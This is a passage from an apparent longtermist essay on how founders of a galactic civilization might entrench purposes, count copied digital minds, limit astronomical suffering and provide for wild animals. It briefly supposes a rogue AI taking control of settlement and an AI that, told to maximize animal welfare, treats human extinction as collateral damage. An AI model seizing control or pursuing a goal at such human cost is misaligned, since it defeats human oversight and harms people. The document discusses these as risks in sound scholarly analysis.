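A constitution with unamendable clauses is the closest existing thing to a fixed purpose. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would affect its basic principles of human dignity and democracy. Until 1808, Article V of the US Constitution forbade any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Such clauses protect whatever the drafters chose, whether good or bad.

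Citizens can escape an entrenched clause by replacing the whole constitution, as Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law allows. A superintelligence might make this impossible. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that AI could enforce permanent constitutions with exact copies of minds committed to the task. They note that such institutions could preserve minority rights or tyranny equally well.

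Charity law offers a model for the trust. In England and the United States, a donor can dedicate money to a charitable purpose permanently. If the purpose becomes impossible, a court can redirect the money to a purpose as close as possible to the original, under a doctrine called cy-près. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. Abolition made the bequest pointless, and in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) the Massachusetts court redirected it to help people freed from slavery.

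Courts are less willing to let a gift be redirected while its original purpose is still possible. Beryl Buck left oil shares for charitable spending in Marin County, one of the richest parts of California, and their value later rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation distributing the money wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a court refused. Founders who dedicate a galaxy to knowledge could cause the same problem on a larger scale, since research might need only a fraction of the stars. They should decide in advance who may redirect a surplus.

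Thomas Jefferson argued for outright ownership in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, when most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead. Madison replied in 1790 that the living have a title only to the earth in its natural state. They also inherit improvements, and owe something to the people who made them. On Madison's reasoning, the founders of a galactic civilization could attach conditions to the computers they built. They would have a much weaker claim to the stars, which they did not make and will probably never visit.

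### Reasons to let the inhabitants decide

One reason to give the new minds control is autonomy. Bales follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating autonomy as partly a social ideal, which people violate when they subject someone's will to their own through coercion or manipulation. An inhabitant could have independent desires and still lack this kind of autonomy if her whole society could do only what its founders wanted.

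People born under an old constitution are in a similar position to the new minds, but they can protest or try to emigrate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests comparable minimum standards for digital minds that can feel. They should be able to state their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. Saying so would achieve little if every star within reach were reserved for one purpose, so that standard would help more if the founders kept some star systems free for minds that leave.

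Fairness is also a reason to let the inhabitants control the resources, because they bear almost all the consequences. A single star with 4 × 10^23 minds would have about 50 trillion minds for every human now alive.

The inhabitants may also correct the founders' mistakes, since they will know what it is like to live under the founders' purpose. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses for ever risks building in errors nobody can see yet.

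Founders who care only about results can weigh this against the danger that the inhabitants will abandon a good purpose. Let p be the probability that the founders chose well, r the probability that the inhabitants would correct a bad choice, and d the probability that they would drop a good one. If a good purpose is worth 1 and a bad one 0, a fixed purpose has an expected value of p, while one that the inhabitants can change has an expected value of

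p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r.

Suppose r is 0.2 and d is 0.3. If the founders are 30% confident in their choice, giving up control raises the expected value from 0.30 to 0.35. If they are 90% confident, it lowers the expected value from 0.90 to 0.65. The case for a fixed purpose therefore depends on a level of confidence about the best use of a galaxy that few people could justify. The model leaves out autonomy and fairness, which would give the founders a reason to hand over control even if doing so somewhat lowered the expected value.

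### Reasons for the designers to set limits

If settlers controlled the resources, they could break the terms on which the other parties agreed to the compromise. An environmentalist, for example, might have given up her claim to a thousand galaxies because the utilitarians promised to leave another thousand untouched. If settlers could vote to mine the second thousand, she would have had little reason to agree, and without her agreement the founders might have fought over the whole share.

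The humans in their preserve have even more to lose. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give digital minds political control once they formed an enormous majority. That control would extend to property rights, and so to the legal title to the preserve. They think the hard part is to keep protecting humans and animals when machines far outnumber and outpace them.

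The speed of digital minds adds to the danger. Suppose the members of a digital society think a thousand times faster than humans, and the society goes through one war, revolution or mass seizure of property per century of its own time. A human neighbour would face one about every five weeks, or some 800 in an 80-year life. If she had a 99% chance of surviving each, she would have about a 0.03% chance of surviving them all. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires extremely stable peace and protection of property. The argument applies mainly to minds that live near humans, since the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away.

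These considerations support limits that protect outsiders, such as a ban on seizing the preserve or another party's galaxies, much more than they support rules about how the inhabitants use their own region. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any protection by asking whether people would accept it for non-digital minds in a similar position. They observe that many people already think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the white rhinos and the British Royal Family. A digital majority could likewise support a human preserve while giving up very little. But the comparison would not justify letting the protected minority decide how everyone else lives.

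The environmentalist's case is harder to classify, because the settlers would be breaking a promise without harming anyone in her galaxies. She could avoid the conflict by insisting that nobody settle there. A promise about an empty galaxy binds no inhabitants, unlike a promise that a populated galaxy will always pursue knowledge, which binds trillions of minds who never made it.

### Designing minds to agree

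Founders may think they can escape the conflict by creating minds that share their purpose. If every inhabitant of the galaxy loves research and wants nothing changed, a vote would confirm the founders' choice. To protect the preserve, Shulman and Bostrom similarly propose a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to do the same.

The new minds' agreement could not make the founders' choice legitimate, because the process that produces their consent takes place before they can consent to it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* calls this a start-up problem. Emma, the paper's imagined AI, also cannot give informed consent because her makers deceive her in order to test her. Founders could avoid the deception by telling the new minds everything, but the start-up problem would remain.

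Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as an adult human. Their example is an unusually compliant mind that copies itself to meet demand for compliance, until the copies form an enormous exploited underclass, even though the original and every copy consented. They also hold that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

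Unanimous approval from 4 × 10^23 inhabitants would mostly be evidence of the designers' skill, so the founders have to justify their terms in some other way. They could show that the terms are good for the inhabitants by standards that do not depend on the inhabitants' approval, or that the terms are needed to protect outsiders.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that saved earlier versions of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to it after seeing their effects. A digital society could review amendments to its rules in the same way, by waking copies of its first inhabitants every thousand years to judge what their descendants had become. This could catch corruption that nobody inside the society would notice. But the founders chose the first inhabitants' values most directly, so giving those inhabitants an absolute veto would come close to fixing the society's purpose. A power to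 delay amendments would be safer.

### Copies and claims per head

If a region's inhabitants own its resources, there has to be a rule for counting the inhabitants. Suppose a region has a million minds, each with an equal vote and an equal share of the energy supply. One mind and all its copies then each make a new copy every day. After 10 days there are 1,024 copies with 0.1% of the votes, and after 20 days they have just over half. After 30 days there are about a billion copies with 99.9% of the votes, and every other mind's share of the energy has fallen from a millionth to about a billionth. A shortage of hardware would not stop the copying for long. At a kilowatt each, a billion copies need about a terawatt, and the Sun's output is about 350 trillion times that.

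Humans could have the same problem if they could reproduce quickly enough. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor and getting a baby every few minutes. Some would have enormous numbers of children they could not support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Societies would surely restrict reproduction, so similar restrictions on digital minds need not be unfair discrimination.

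One possible rule would assign claims to lineages, so that a creator has to share its vote with its copies. A billion copies would then have a billionth of a vote each, and copying would gain the lineage no extra votes. The rule would have to cover every mind a creator makes, or the creator could avoid it by making each one slightly different.

The rule becomes harder to defend as copies diverge. After a thousand years, a copy may have friends and convictions of its own, yet only a billionth of a neighbour's vote because of something its ancestor did. The US Senate also gives people unequal voting power, since Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status, but that equal status does not always require equal treatment. To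 stop anyone profiting from illegal mass replication, they would allow limits on the political power of the resulting copies, although the copies themselves would have broken no law.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest another rule, under which a mind might have to post a bond large enough to meet its copies' needs before making them. A mind that has a permanent income of 10 kilowatts and needs one to live could support nine copies, so daily doubling would stop on the fourth day. The bond would protect the copies from poverty, but if each mind still had a vote, rich minds could win elections by paying to create more voters.

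A third rule would ration permits to reproduce. Quotas limit both votes and costs directly, but they restrict a freedom most people value, and enforcing them would require inspecting every computer that could run a mind. A region could avoid the strictest quotas by using lineage claims for votes and bonds for living costs. Bostrom and Shulman note that any guaranteed income covering the new minds would need rules on reproduction in the short run, while one for humans alone would need them only in the very long run.

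The founders would have to obey these rules too. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Founders who filled a galaxy with loyal minds and gave each a vote would still control the galaxy, even if the minds officially owned it. If all copies of one design had to share a single vote, a founder could not win by making a trillion of them.

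### When free civilizations choose the same life

Fair rules for counting minds would not guarantee a good outcome by every standard. MacAskill, of Forethought, imagines many future beings who each try to make their own lives as good as possible and, without misjudging their own interests, converge on the same best life. On the Saturation View, the world they create could be far worse than one in which different groups lived very different lives.

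If the inhabitants care about variety, then variety is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they helped to provide it. Suppose there are a million civilizations, and each one that takes up an unusual life loses 10 units of value but gives every civilization, including itself, 0.001 units. If all of them do this, each gains 1,000 units and loses 10. But a civilization that acts alone loses almost 10, so each has a reason to live the most popular life and hope that the others don't.

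Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers how people might fund goods they value for moral reasons. Voluntary contracts seem promising, but each party still does best if the others pay, and an advanced mind could even change itself to stop valuing the good. Social pressure probably works only in groups of hundreds or thousands. Governments have solved this free-rider problem by taxing everyone, so the essay favours spreading power widely under institutions that can still tax people for the goods they vote for. It warns against giving individuals total control of their own resources or dividing power among millions of independent states.

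Outright ownership of separate galaxies would be an extreme case of this fragmentation. A common government would be almost useless at that distance, because messages such as tax demands could take millions of years to arrive. Founders could instead build coordination into the original terms by giving each galaxy a different starting way of life, and extra stars to galaxies with less attractive ones. This would limit the inhabitants' choices, but they might have agreed to that limit if they could have met beforehand.

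The essay also discusses how civilizations could cooperate without contact. If distant minds reason alike, each can treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will decide. A civilization that chose the popular life would have to expect the others to choose it too, so it could not hope that they would supply variety. To produce variety, each would have to pick at random from a long list of good lives. This depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, under which an act can be worth doing because of what it indicates, even if it has no effect elsewhere.

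Civilizations need to coordinate to produce variety only if they would otherwise converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to expect only limited agreement. People with very different moral views now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, partly because these are useful for almost any goal, but they may still disagree about what they ultimately want. If free civilizations went on disagreeing about the best life, they would produce some variety without trying. A total utilitarian would see no loss in convergence if civilizations all chose the life with the most welfare per unit of resources.

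### Leaving options open

MacAskill's idea of viatopia suggests which of these decisions the founders should leave to others. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards a near-best future, without specifying what that future would contain. MacAskill compares aiming for it to what travellers lost in the wilderness do when they climb to higher ground without knowing where they should end up. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks past utopias now look dystopian and ours would look no better to our descendants. Fixing problems one at a time gives no guidance when many enormous problems arrive at once, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence.

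His provisional list of what such a society needs starts with goods that are useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time, and making these structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

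Keeping options open therefore requires entrenching some rules. MacAskill is writing about human society in the coming years, but the same reasoning favours a particular kind of trust for the share. Its founders would entrench the procedures for changing the trust's purpose and the few protections that outsiders need, but let the inhabitants amend the purpose itself. They could also give any other restriction an expiry date, and settle only a few galaxies until the first inhabitants had had time to disagree with the founders.

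Even if the founders entrench nothing, they could still close off the future by their choice of which minds to create. If they filled a galaxy with minds that could never want a different purpose for it, those minds would have no reason to use their power to amend that purpose. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many specific permanent choices early, and especially against changes that might by mistake remove the will to reverse them.

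## Limiting suffering in populated space

If founders let a region's inhabitants change its purpose, the inhabitants might change it to something cruel. A region could also fill with misery that nobody intended. Researchers call such dangers suffering risks, or s-risks. Tobias Baumann's definition, cited in Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (2025), covers scenarios with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. Such a future could still be mostly happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones. That future would have ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and people disagree about whether it would be good.

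### How suffering could outweigh happiness

One way to give suffering priority is to weight it. Suppose a unit of suffering counts as much as w units of happiness, and a fraction f of all the welfare in a region, good and bad together, is suffering. The value per unit of welfare is then

(1 − f) − w × f,

which is positive only if f is below 1/(1 + w).

| Weight on suffering (w) | Largest acceptable fraction of suffering |
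|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

It is hard to predict whether a settled region would meet these limits, because forecasts of future happiness and suffering differ enormously. Some prominent effective altruists have privately estimated that the future will contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk also expects more happiness than suffering, but considers that ratio far too high because it leaves almost no room for the forecaster to be wrong. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the million-to-one forecast and gives a 1% chance to a future of the same size with equal amounts of happiness and suffering. Her expected happiness is then only about 200 times her expected suffering. If she gives suffering 1,000 times as much weight as happiness, she should expect settlement to do more harm than good.

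But even a weight of 1,000 permits a great deal of misery. A star with 4 × 10^23 digital minds would pass the test with nearly 4 × 10^20 of them in misery, if their misery were as intense as the others' happiness. That is about 50 billion miserable minds for every human now alive. Some people conclude that no amount of happiness can outweigh a sufficiently terrible life. Philosophers call this a lexical view, because it ranks outcomes by the worst suffering first, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter.

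Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a lexical view, without endorsing it, from two premises that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
2. Adding happy lives to a population makes things worse if enough lives that are slightly not worth living come with them.

Suppose that enough tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, and that enough slightly bad lives outweigh any happy population. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a thousand slightly bad ones, then on a separable view a million tortured lives would be no worse than a billion slightly bad ones, and so on for any larger number. That contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, it must then also outweigh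 any happy population. A galaxy of happy lives would therefore make the world worse if it contained one tortured life.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject part of the argument. A total utilitarian rejects the first premise, and so has to say that enough lives just short of being worth living are worse than ten billion people in lifelong agony. Someone who rejects the second has to say that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Denying that we can always compare two populations helps little, because Mogensen shows that a weaker conclusion survives, that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. The proof does not apply to separate aggregation because, despite its name, it is not separable.

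People often support the lexical view with Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen thinks readers sympathize with the citizens who walk away because they think the child's treatment is wrong. Walking away does nothing to help her, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to improve the outcome. When he imagines the child in a distant country, where her misery is not the source of the city's happiness, he no longer thinks the city must sacrifice its happiness to save her. Most suffering in a settled galaxy would probably be a by-product, so the story is weaker evidence for leaving the galaxy empty than it first appears.

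The most serious problem with the lexical view is that it seems to favour extinction, since somebody will almost certainly live a tortured life if humanity continues. Mogensen suggests that the threshold could be so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. This is harder to believe about the non-human share, because one star could support about 2 × 10^31 successive lives. If each had even a one-in-10^30 chance of falling below the threshold, we would expect about 20 such lives. Mogensen adds that a ranking of populations does not settle what we ought to do, and that we may have other reasons to conserve humanity. In a compromise future, though, the human preserve already conserves humanity, so these reasons give little support to populating the rest.

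Some people object to how the risks and benefits are distributed, whatever the totals. If founders leave a galaxy empty, nobody exists to miss the happiness, but if they create a miserable mind, that mind suffers. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* starts from this asymmetry. If you would not inflict severe suffering on someone to create new happy people, why expand into space when that predictably allows others to inflict it?

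Knutsson supports a similar view with an example about driving. It seems right to drive a little recklessly to get a badly injured person to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to do so to make somebody's pleasure more intense. He calls the added pleasure a pure benefit, meaning that it reduces nothing bad, and suggests that a happy existence may be a pure benefit to a newly created mind. Risks are also harder to justify when the people exposed to them have not consented and someone else gets the benefit. He concludes that efforts to create positive value should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

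Parents also expose their children to risks without consent, and few people condemn them for it. One defence is that the child who bears the risk stands to gain a good life. The founders of a digital town could offer the same defence, since each citizen has a very good chance of being happy, but it would not apply to a mind that exists only as a victim in someone's simulation.

### Where the suffering would come from

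DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause. Some suffering would be a side effect of large projects, some would be deliberate, and some would come from processes that no agent directs, such as the lives of wild animals on newly seeded planets.

Suffering could arise as a side effect even if every citizen were happy. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects advanced civilizations to run enormous numbers of simulations. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to estimate what aliens are like, and most of the simulated animals would die painfully soon after birth. A civilization preparing for war might simulate battles in enough detail that the simulated soldiers could suffer. He also worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough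 that we would think they suffered. None of these minds could vote or complain, and a census of citizens would not count them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an AI indifferent to suffering would create minds that suffer whenever they were even slightly useful. It compares this indifference to that of evolution, which produced vast numbers of suffering animals without aiming to. An aligned AI would not be indifferent to suffering, but the inhabitants of a free region could build other systems that were.

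Deliberate cruelty would need only a few people. Researchers on s-risks worry about sadists and psychopaths who gain power, and Knutsson notes that such people would be far more dangerous if they could create new minds. A tyrant who controlled a star's computers could create trillions of victims instead of being limited to an existing population.

Settlements might also go to war. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would grow so different, biologically and politically, that they would fear one another, and that no central government could keep the peace between settlements so far apart. Distance weakens some motives for war, because a galaxy millions of light years away has little that its neighbours could use at home, but fear of attack could still be enough to start one. A war that only destroyed minds would mostly eliminate happiness. Someone with a suffering-focused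 view would worry more about what the victors might do to prisoners.

One party may also threaten to do something terrible by another's standards unless it gets what it wants. Forethought warns that even a small risk of threats being carried out could cancel much of what groups with different values gain by trading. For someone who gives suffering 1,000 times as much weight as happiness, a faction that spent 0.1% of a region's resources on misery would cancel the value of all the rest, assuming that misery and happiness take the same resources to produce. Threats that nobody carries out would also do harm, since they could transfer resources from people who would never make threats to people who would. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice, but doubts that the factions could agree on a lasting legal system that reliably did so.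 Little work on threats is public, partly because learning about them can make them more likely.

Each of these causes may be improbable, but people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many improbable things will happen. If there were 20 independent causes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 64%. These causes are probably not independent, however. A society that monitored its computers carefully would avoid several at once, so its overall risk could be much lower.

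### Tomasik's estimate

In an essay first written in December 2011 and last updated in July 2019, Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that settlement of space by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. He counts suffering but not happiness, so a total utilitarian could accept the figure and still welcome settlement. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he gives almost the same claim a probability of 72% and describes most of the numbers there as quick intuitive guesses.

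For each way settlement might reduce suffering, he looks for a corresponding way it might increase it. For example, settlers might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found animals there, and settlers might bring Earth's animals with them. He expects total suffering to rise even if every reachable planet had suffering animals and settlers rescued them all. The Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilization that used all of that output could run vastly more minds than any biosphere supports, and total suffering would fall only if suffering were extremely rare among those minds.

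This is a good reason to expect settlement to add some suffering, and it makes 70% look rather low. Tomasik allows that settlers might persuade alien civilizations to treat their simulated minds better, or might discover that ordinary physical processes contain suffering that engineers could remove. The estimate is less informative about how much suffering there would be. Someone who weights suffering by 1,000 needs to know whether it would be a hundredth of all welfare or a millionth, and 70% is compatible with either.

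A common reply is that if humans leave space empty, somebody else may settle it. Tomasik considers the case of aliens, and supposes that their settlement would have a value of −1 and settlement guided by human values a value of −0.5. If aliens would otherwise come with probability P, human settlement is less bad when P is above 0.5. But human settlement might stop being guided by human values, perhaps because a rogue AI takes control, and he supposes that this would be as bad as alien settlement. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected value of settling is −0.75, so settling is less bad only when P is above 0.75. He finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

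The answer changes a great deal with different inputs. Let Q be the probability of losing control, and let s be the suffering in a controlled settlement as a fraction of the suffering in an alien one. Human settlement is the lesser evil when

P > Q + (1 − Q) × s.

A compromise future depends on an aligned AI, so Q might be far below 50%. If Q and s were both 5%, the threshold would be about 10%, and many people who are unsure about aliens could put P at least that high. Supporters of settlement would have to show that their safeguards could reduce suffering to a twentieth of what aliens would cause, and nobody knows how much suffering aliens would cause.

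Other humans may also take whatever the founders leave empty. Tomasik expects some people to keep developing the technology regardless of what others want, and to end up with most of the world's power. He therefore advises people who want to reduce suffering to accept expansion in exchange for stronger safety measures, because a good chance of preventing much of the suffering is worth more to them than a tiny chance of preventing all of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also recommends cooperation. If others would populate the share anyway, people who would rather leave it empty have a strong interest in which safeguards it gets.

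### Comparing the safeguards

Supporters of settlement can reply that careful design would remove most of the causes of suffering. Minds built on Pearce's gradients of bliss would learn from their mistakes without pain, and Shulman's error-correcting machines could preserve that design for billions of years. But good intentions have not always prevented suffering. Hardly anyone wants animals to suffer, yet people have used technology to build factory farms. Error correction protects only against accidental changes, so it would not stop an inhabitant from deliberately writing a cruel program.

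A guaranteed welfare floor would deal with many of these cases. The region's computers would check every process, including simulations and subroutines that nobody thought of as minds, and pause or adjust any whose welfare fell below a set level. A floor at zero would rule out grief and heartbreak, which the inhabitants might want to be able to feel, while a lower one would stop only the worst suffering. Future decision-makers might tolerate some suffering out of respect for autonomy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this could be a very serious mistake if suffering weighs extremely heavily. People with lexical views would also set the floor in different places. Mogensen's version concerns whole lives, so a few minutes of agony in a long and happy life need not count. Tomasik leans towards the view that no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme pain, such as that of an animal disembowelled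 by a predator while conscious, so on his view the computers would have to intervene within moments.

Inspecting the programs that a region runs would help find minds that a floor had failed to protect. It would also expose secret cruelty and could reveal that someone was preparing to carry out a threat. But the inhabitants would lose much of their privacy, and the inspectors would gain power that a cruel person might want. Having two separate groups of inspectors check each other would reduce this danger, but would take roughly twice the resources.

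A right to leave, or to end one's own life, would protect minds that knew they were in trouble and could say so. The region could offer a move or a pause before death, since a paused mind feels nothing and could resume once its circumstances had improved. The right would do little for a subroutine that cannot ask for anything, or for a prisoner whose captor ignores the right. Others could also pressure an unwanted mind into ending its life. The right therefore works best alongside the floor, which would improve a mind's life before the mind had reason to want to end it.

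The founders could also allow new colonies only if they follow common rules and are close enough to monitor. This would reduce the danger of war between distant regions. But it would leave many galaxies unused, and whoever enforced the limit would need control over every launch. The limit would also do nothing about cruelty inside the permitted region.

Filling a region with hedonium and having an unfeeling AI run it would remove the agents who might be cruel, go to war or make threats. But outsiders could still seize the region, a design error could produce dolorium, and perfectionists would object to the loss of every other good.

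| Safeguard | Mainly prevents | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare floor | Neglect, painful simulations and subroutines | Errors in measuring welfare | Computing power, some freedom |
| Inspection | Hidden cruelty, preparations for threats | Corrupt inspectors | Privacy |
| Right to leave or to end one's life | Prolonged misery of minds that can ask | Minds that cannot ask | Spare star systems, danger of pressure |
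| Limits on settlement | War between distant regions | Cruelty within the region | Unused galaxies, central control |
| Hedonium without agents | Cruelty, war and threats from inside | Design errors, seizure from outside | Every good except pleasure |

The share of resources worth spending on these protections depends on how heavily one weights suffering. Suppose suffering would make up 0.05% of a region's welfare, and safeguards would remove nine tenths of it. Someone who gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness should be willing to spend up to 47% of the region's resources on them, while someone who weights the two equally should spend no more than 0.09%. They could still agree on many safeguards, because those that need few resources, such as automatic checks for extreme distress, might be worthwhile to both.

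### Enforcement after departure

Safeguards have to survive without outside help once settlers have travelled far enough. If settlers in a galaxy 10 million light years away abolished their welfare floor, the news would take 10 million years to reach the founders' descendants, and any response would take at least as long to arrive. To minds a thousand times faster than ours, that 20-million-year wait would feel like 20 billion years. Eventually the expansion of space will carry separate groups of galaxies so far apart that no response could ever arrive.

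Sending a fleet immediately after the settlers would not solve the problem. If the founders discover a cruel plan one year after a launch, a ship sent then at the settlers' speed would arrive a year after them. Machines that double in number every month would by then have made about 4,000 copies of each original, so a small fleet would probably lose. A fleet strong enough to win might look like an invasion to every other settlement and cause the wars that Torres feared. Punishment would hardly deter anyone, because it would arrive millions of years after the crime.

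Founders would therefore have to send enforcement with the settlers. They could build the welfare floor into the design of every computer the colony's machines can make, and put independent inspectors in each galaxy. The floor would then be one of the few rules the inhabitants could not amend. People who value self-government could accept this more easily than a fixed purpose, since a ban on torture leaves people free to choose almost any way of life. But a mistake in the floor would be as hard to correct from a distance as an abuse.

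A long trial near home would reduce that risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering recommends precautionary measures to shape pivotal new technologies, and a machine that copies itself from star to star would be one of the most important. Within 100 light years of the Sun, a report and a response would take no more than about 200 years, so founders could observe failures and repair them. The reachable region shrinks over billions of years, so a 10,000-year trial would lose only a few millionths of it. People who fear that the settlers will cause suffering should insist on examining the machines during the trial, because after departure they would learn of any failure far too late to help its first victims.

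## Providing for biological animals

Most safeguards for new regions protect designed minds, so they don't cover wild animals, which already live on land that a compromise would reserve for humans. Factions win a share of the future by offering or threatening something, which wild animals can't do, so they have no voice in the bargain.

Baum and Owe accept that this limits how fair any agreement can be. A just process arguably has to consider everyone a decision affects, but they can't all take part, so proxies may be the best anyone can arrange. A human proxy for animals would have to use some of her own influence on their behalf. What she could achieve depends on how much the animals need and what she asks for.

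### Where to place the claim

One option is to provide for animals from the human share. Baum and Owe would do this by preserving Earth for humans and other Earth life together. The animals would keep their habitats, but the humans who governed the preserve could still treat them as they do now. Farmers raise more than 80 billion land animals a year for slaughter.

In a March 2026 post, Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research organization Wild Animal Initiative, estimated a chance of about 30% that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. By going well for animals, he means that good experiences outweigh bad ones by a clearly better ratio than today. An AI aligned with average present-day values would inherit their tolerance of factory farms, and locking in those values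 would stop moral concern from spreading. Cheap cultivated meat might end animal farming anyway, but it would not help wild animals. He wrote the post in a few days and calls himself very uncertain.

A separate reserve would protect animals from changes in human opinion. Trustees, perhaps including an AI, would hold land or a whole planet for the animals and could forbid farming there. But most wild animals live among people or move between regions, so creating the reserve would mean dividing the Earth or moving its inhabitants. The trustees would also need to know what is good for the animals, which is the hardest part.

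A limit on all uses, such as a rule against creating or keeping animals whose lives are bad, would bind humans in their preserve and settlers in distant galaxies alike. It would cover animals on newly seeded planets, which a reserve on Earth could not protect. It would not secure any habitat, so it works best combined with one of the territorial options.

A limit is also safer than telling an AI to maximize animal welfare. Eckerström Liedholm warns of a "tyranny of the tiny", in which an AI that counted the interests of marine copepods and other tiny, extremely numerous animals might treat human extinction as minor collateral damage.

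The remaining option is to give animals no claim. Someone might defend this by denying that animals matter, but a total utilitarian could count their welfare in full and still defend it by arguing that the energy they use could produce more welfare in digital minds. Baum and Owe consider this possibility in a version of their replacement question that covers all Earth life. They point out that a person can reject any special status for humans and still be troubled by killing every living thing to make room for something better.

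### How little the claim costs

The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Plants and algae store a little over 10^14 watts of this as the food on which nearly all animals depend. The stored energy is about a third of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

The amount is still large in absolute terms. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could run about 170 trillion digital minds at a kilowatt each, which is not negligible to anyone who judges the preserve by absolute amounts, as Haggstrom does. But the same objection applies to keeping the Earth for humans, and once the parties have agreed to that, letting animals live there takes almost nothing more from the non-human share.

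The difficult disagreement is about what to do for the animals, and extra galaxies would not settle it. An environmentalist and an animal welfare advocate may both want to keep a forest, but the environmentalist wants nobody to interfere with it, while the advocate wants fewer of its animals to starve.

### Whether wild lives are good

In a stable population, each breeding pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being* observes that most of the others die before breeding, through accidents, starvation or disease. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) reports that a trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000. Even if a trout bred only once and laid 200 eggs, 99% of her offspring would have to die before breeding.

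The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that most animals are not the large vertebrates people picture, and that most die young after lives that contain little but suffering. He infers that suffering predominates in nature. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen also thinks that wild animals' lives are mostly bad, and that humans have a duty to help. Sivula notes a gap in Horta's inference, since many of the young die before they can feel anything. An egg eaten before its nervous system develops, for example, does not suffer.

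The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave a more theoretical argument in 1995. He assumed that animals evolved to feel enjoyment when they succeed in reproducing and suffering when they fail, and that both feelings use up biological resources. When more animals fail than succeed, suffering uses these resources more often, so natural selection makes each animal's suffering from failure less intense than its enjoyment would be from success. Ng thought that this difference was too small to make up for the greater number of failures, so total suffering would exceed total enjoyment.

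In Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, he and the economist Zach Groff found an error in that last step. Let an animal's enjoyment or suffering equal its cost raised to a power a, where a lies between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit of cost buys less feeling. The cheapest way to produce a given gap between success and failure then makes the enjoyment of each success

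n^(a/(1 − a))

times as great as the suffering of each failure. With 100 failures for every success, the results are as follows.

| Power a | Enjoyment per success ÷ suffering per failure | Total enjoyment ÷ total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Suffering predominates if *a* is below one half, and enjoyment if it is above. Nobody has measured *a* for any species, so Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect either result. They also try a logarithmic function, based partly on how people perceive differences between stimuli. Under this function, animals with more intense experiences may have a worse balance of enjoyment and suffering, but Groff and Ng present this only as an illustration. The model leaves out a lot, since real animals feel pleasure and pain throughout their lives, whether or not they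 breed.

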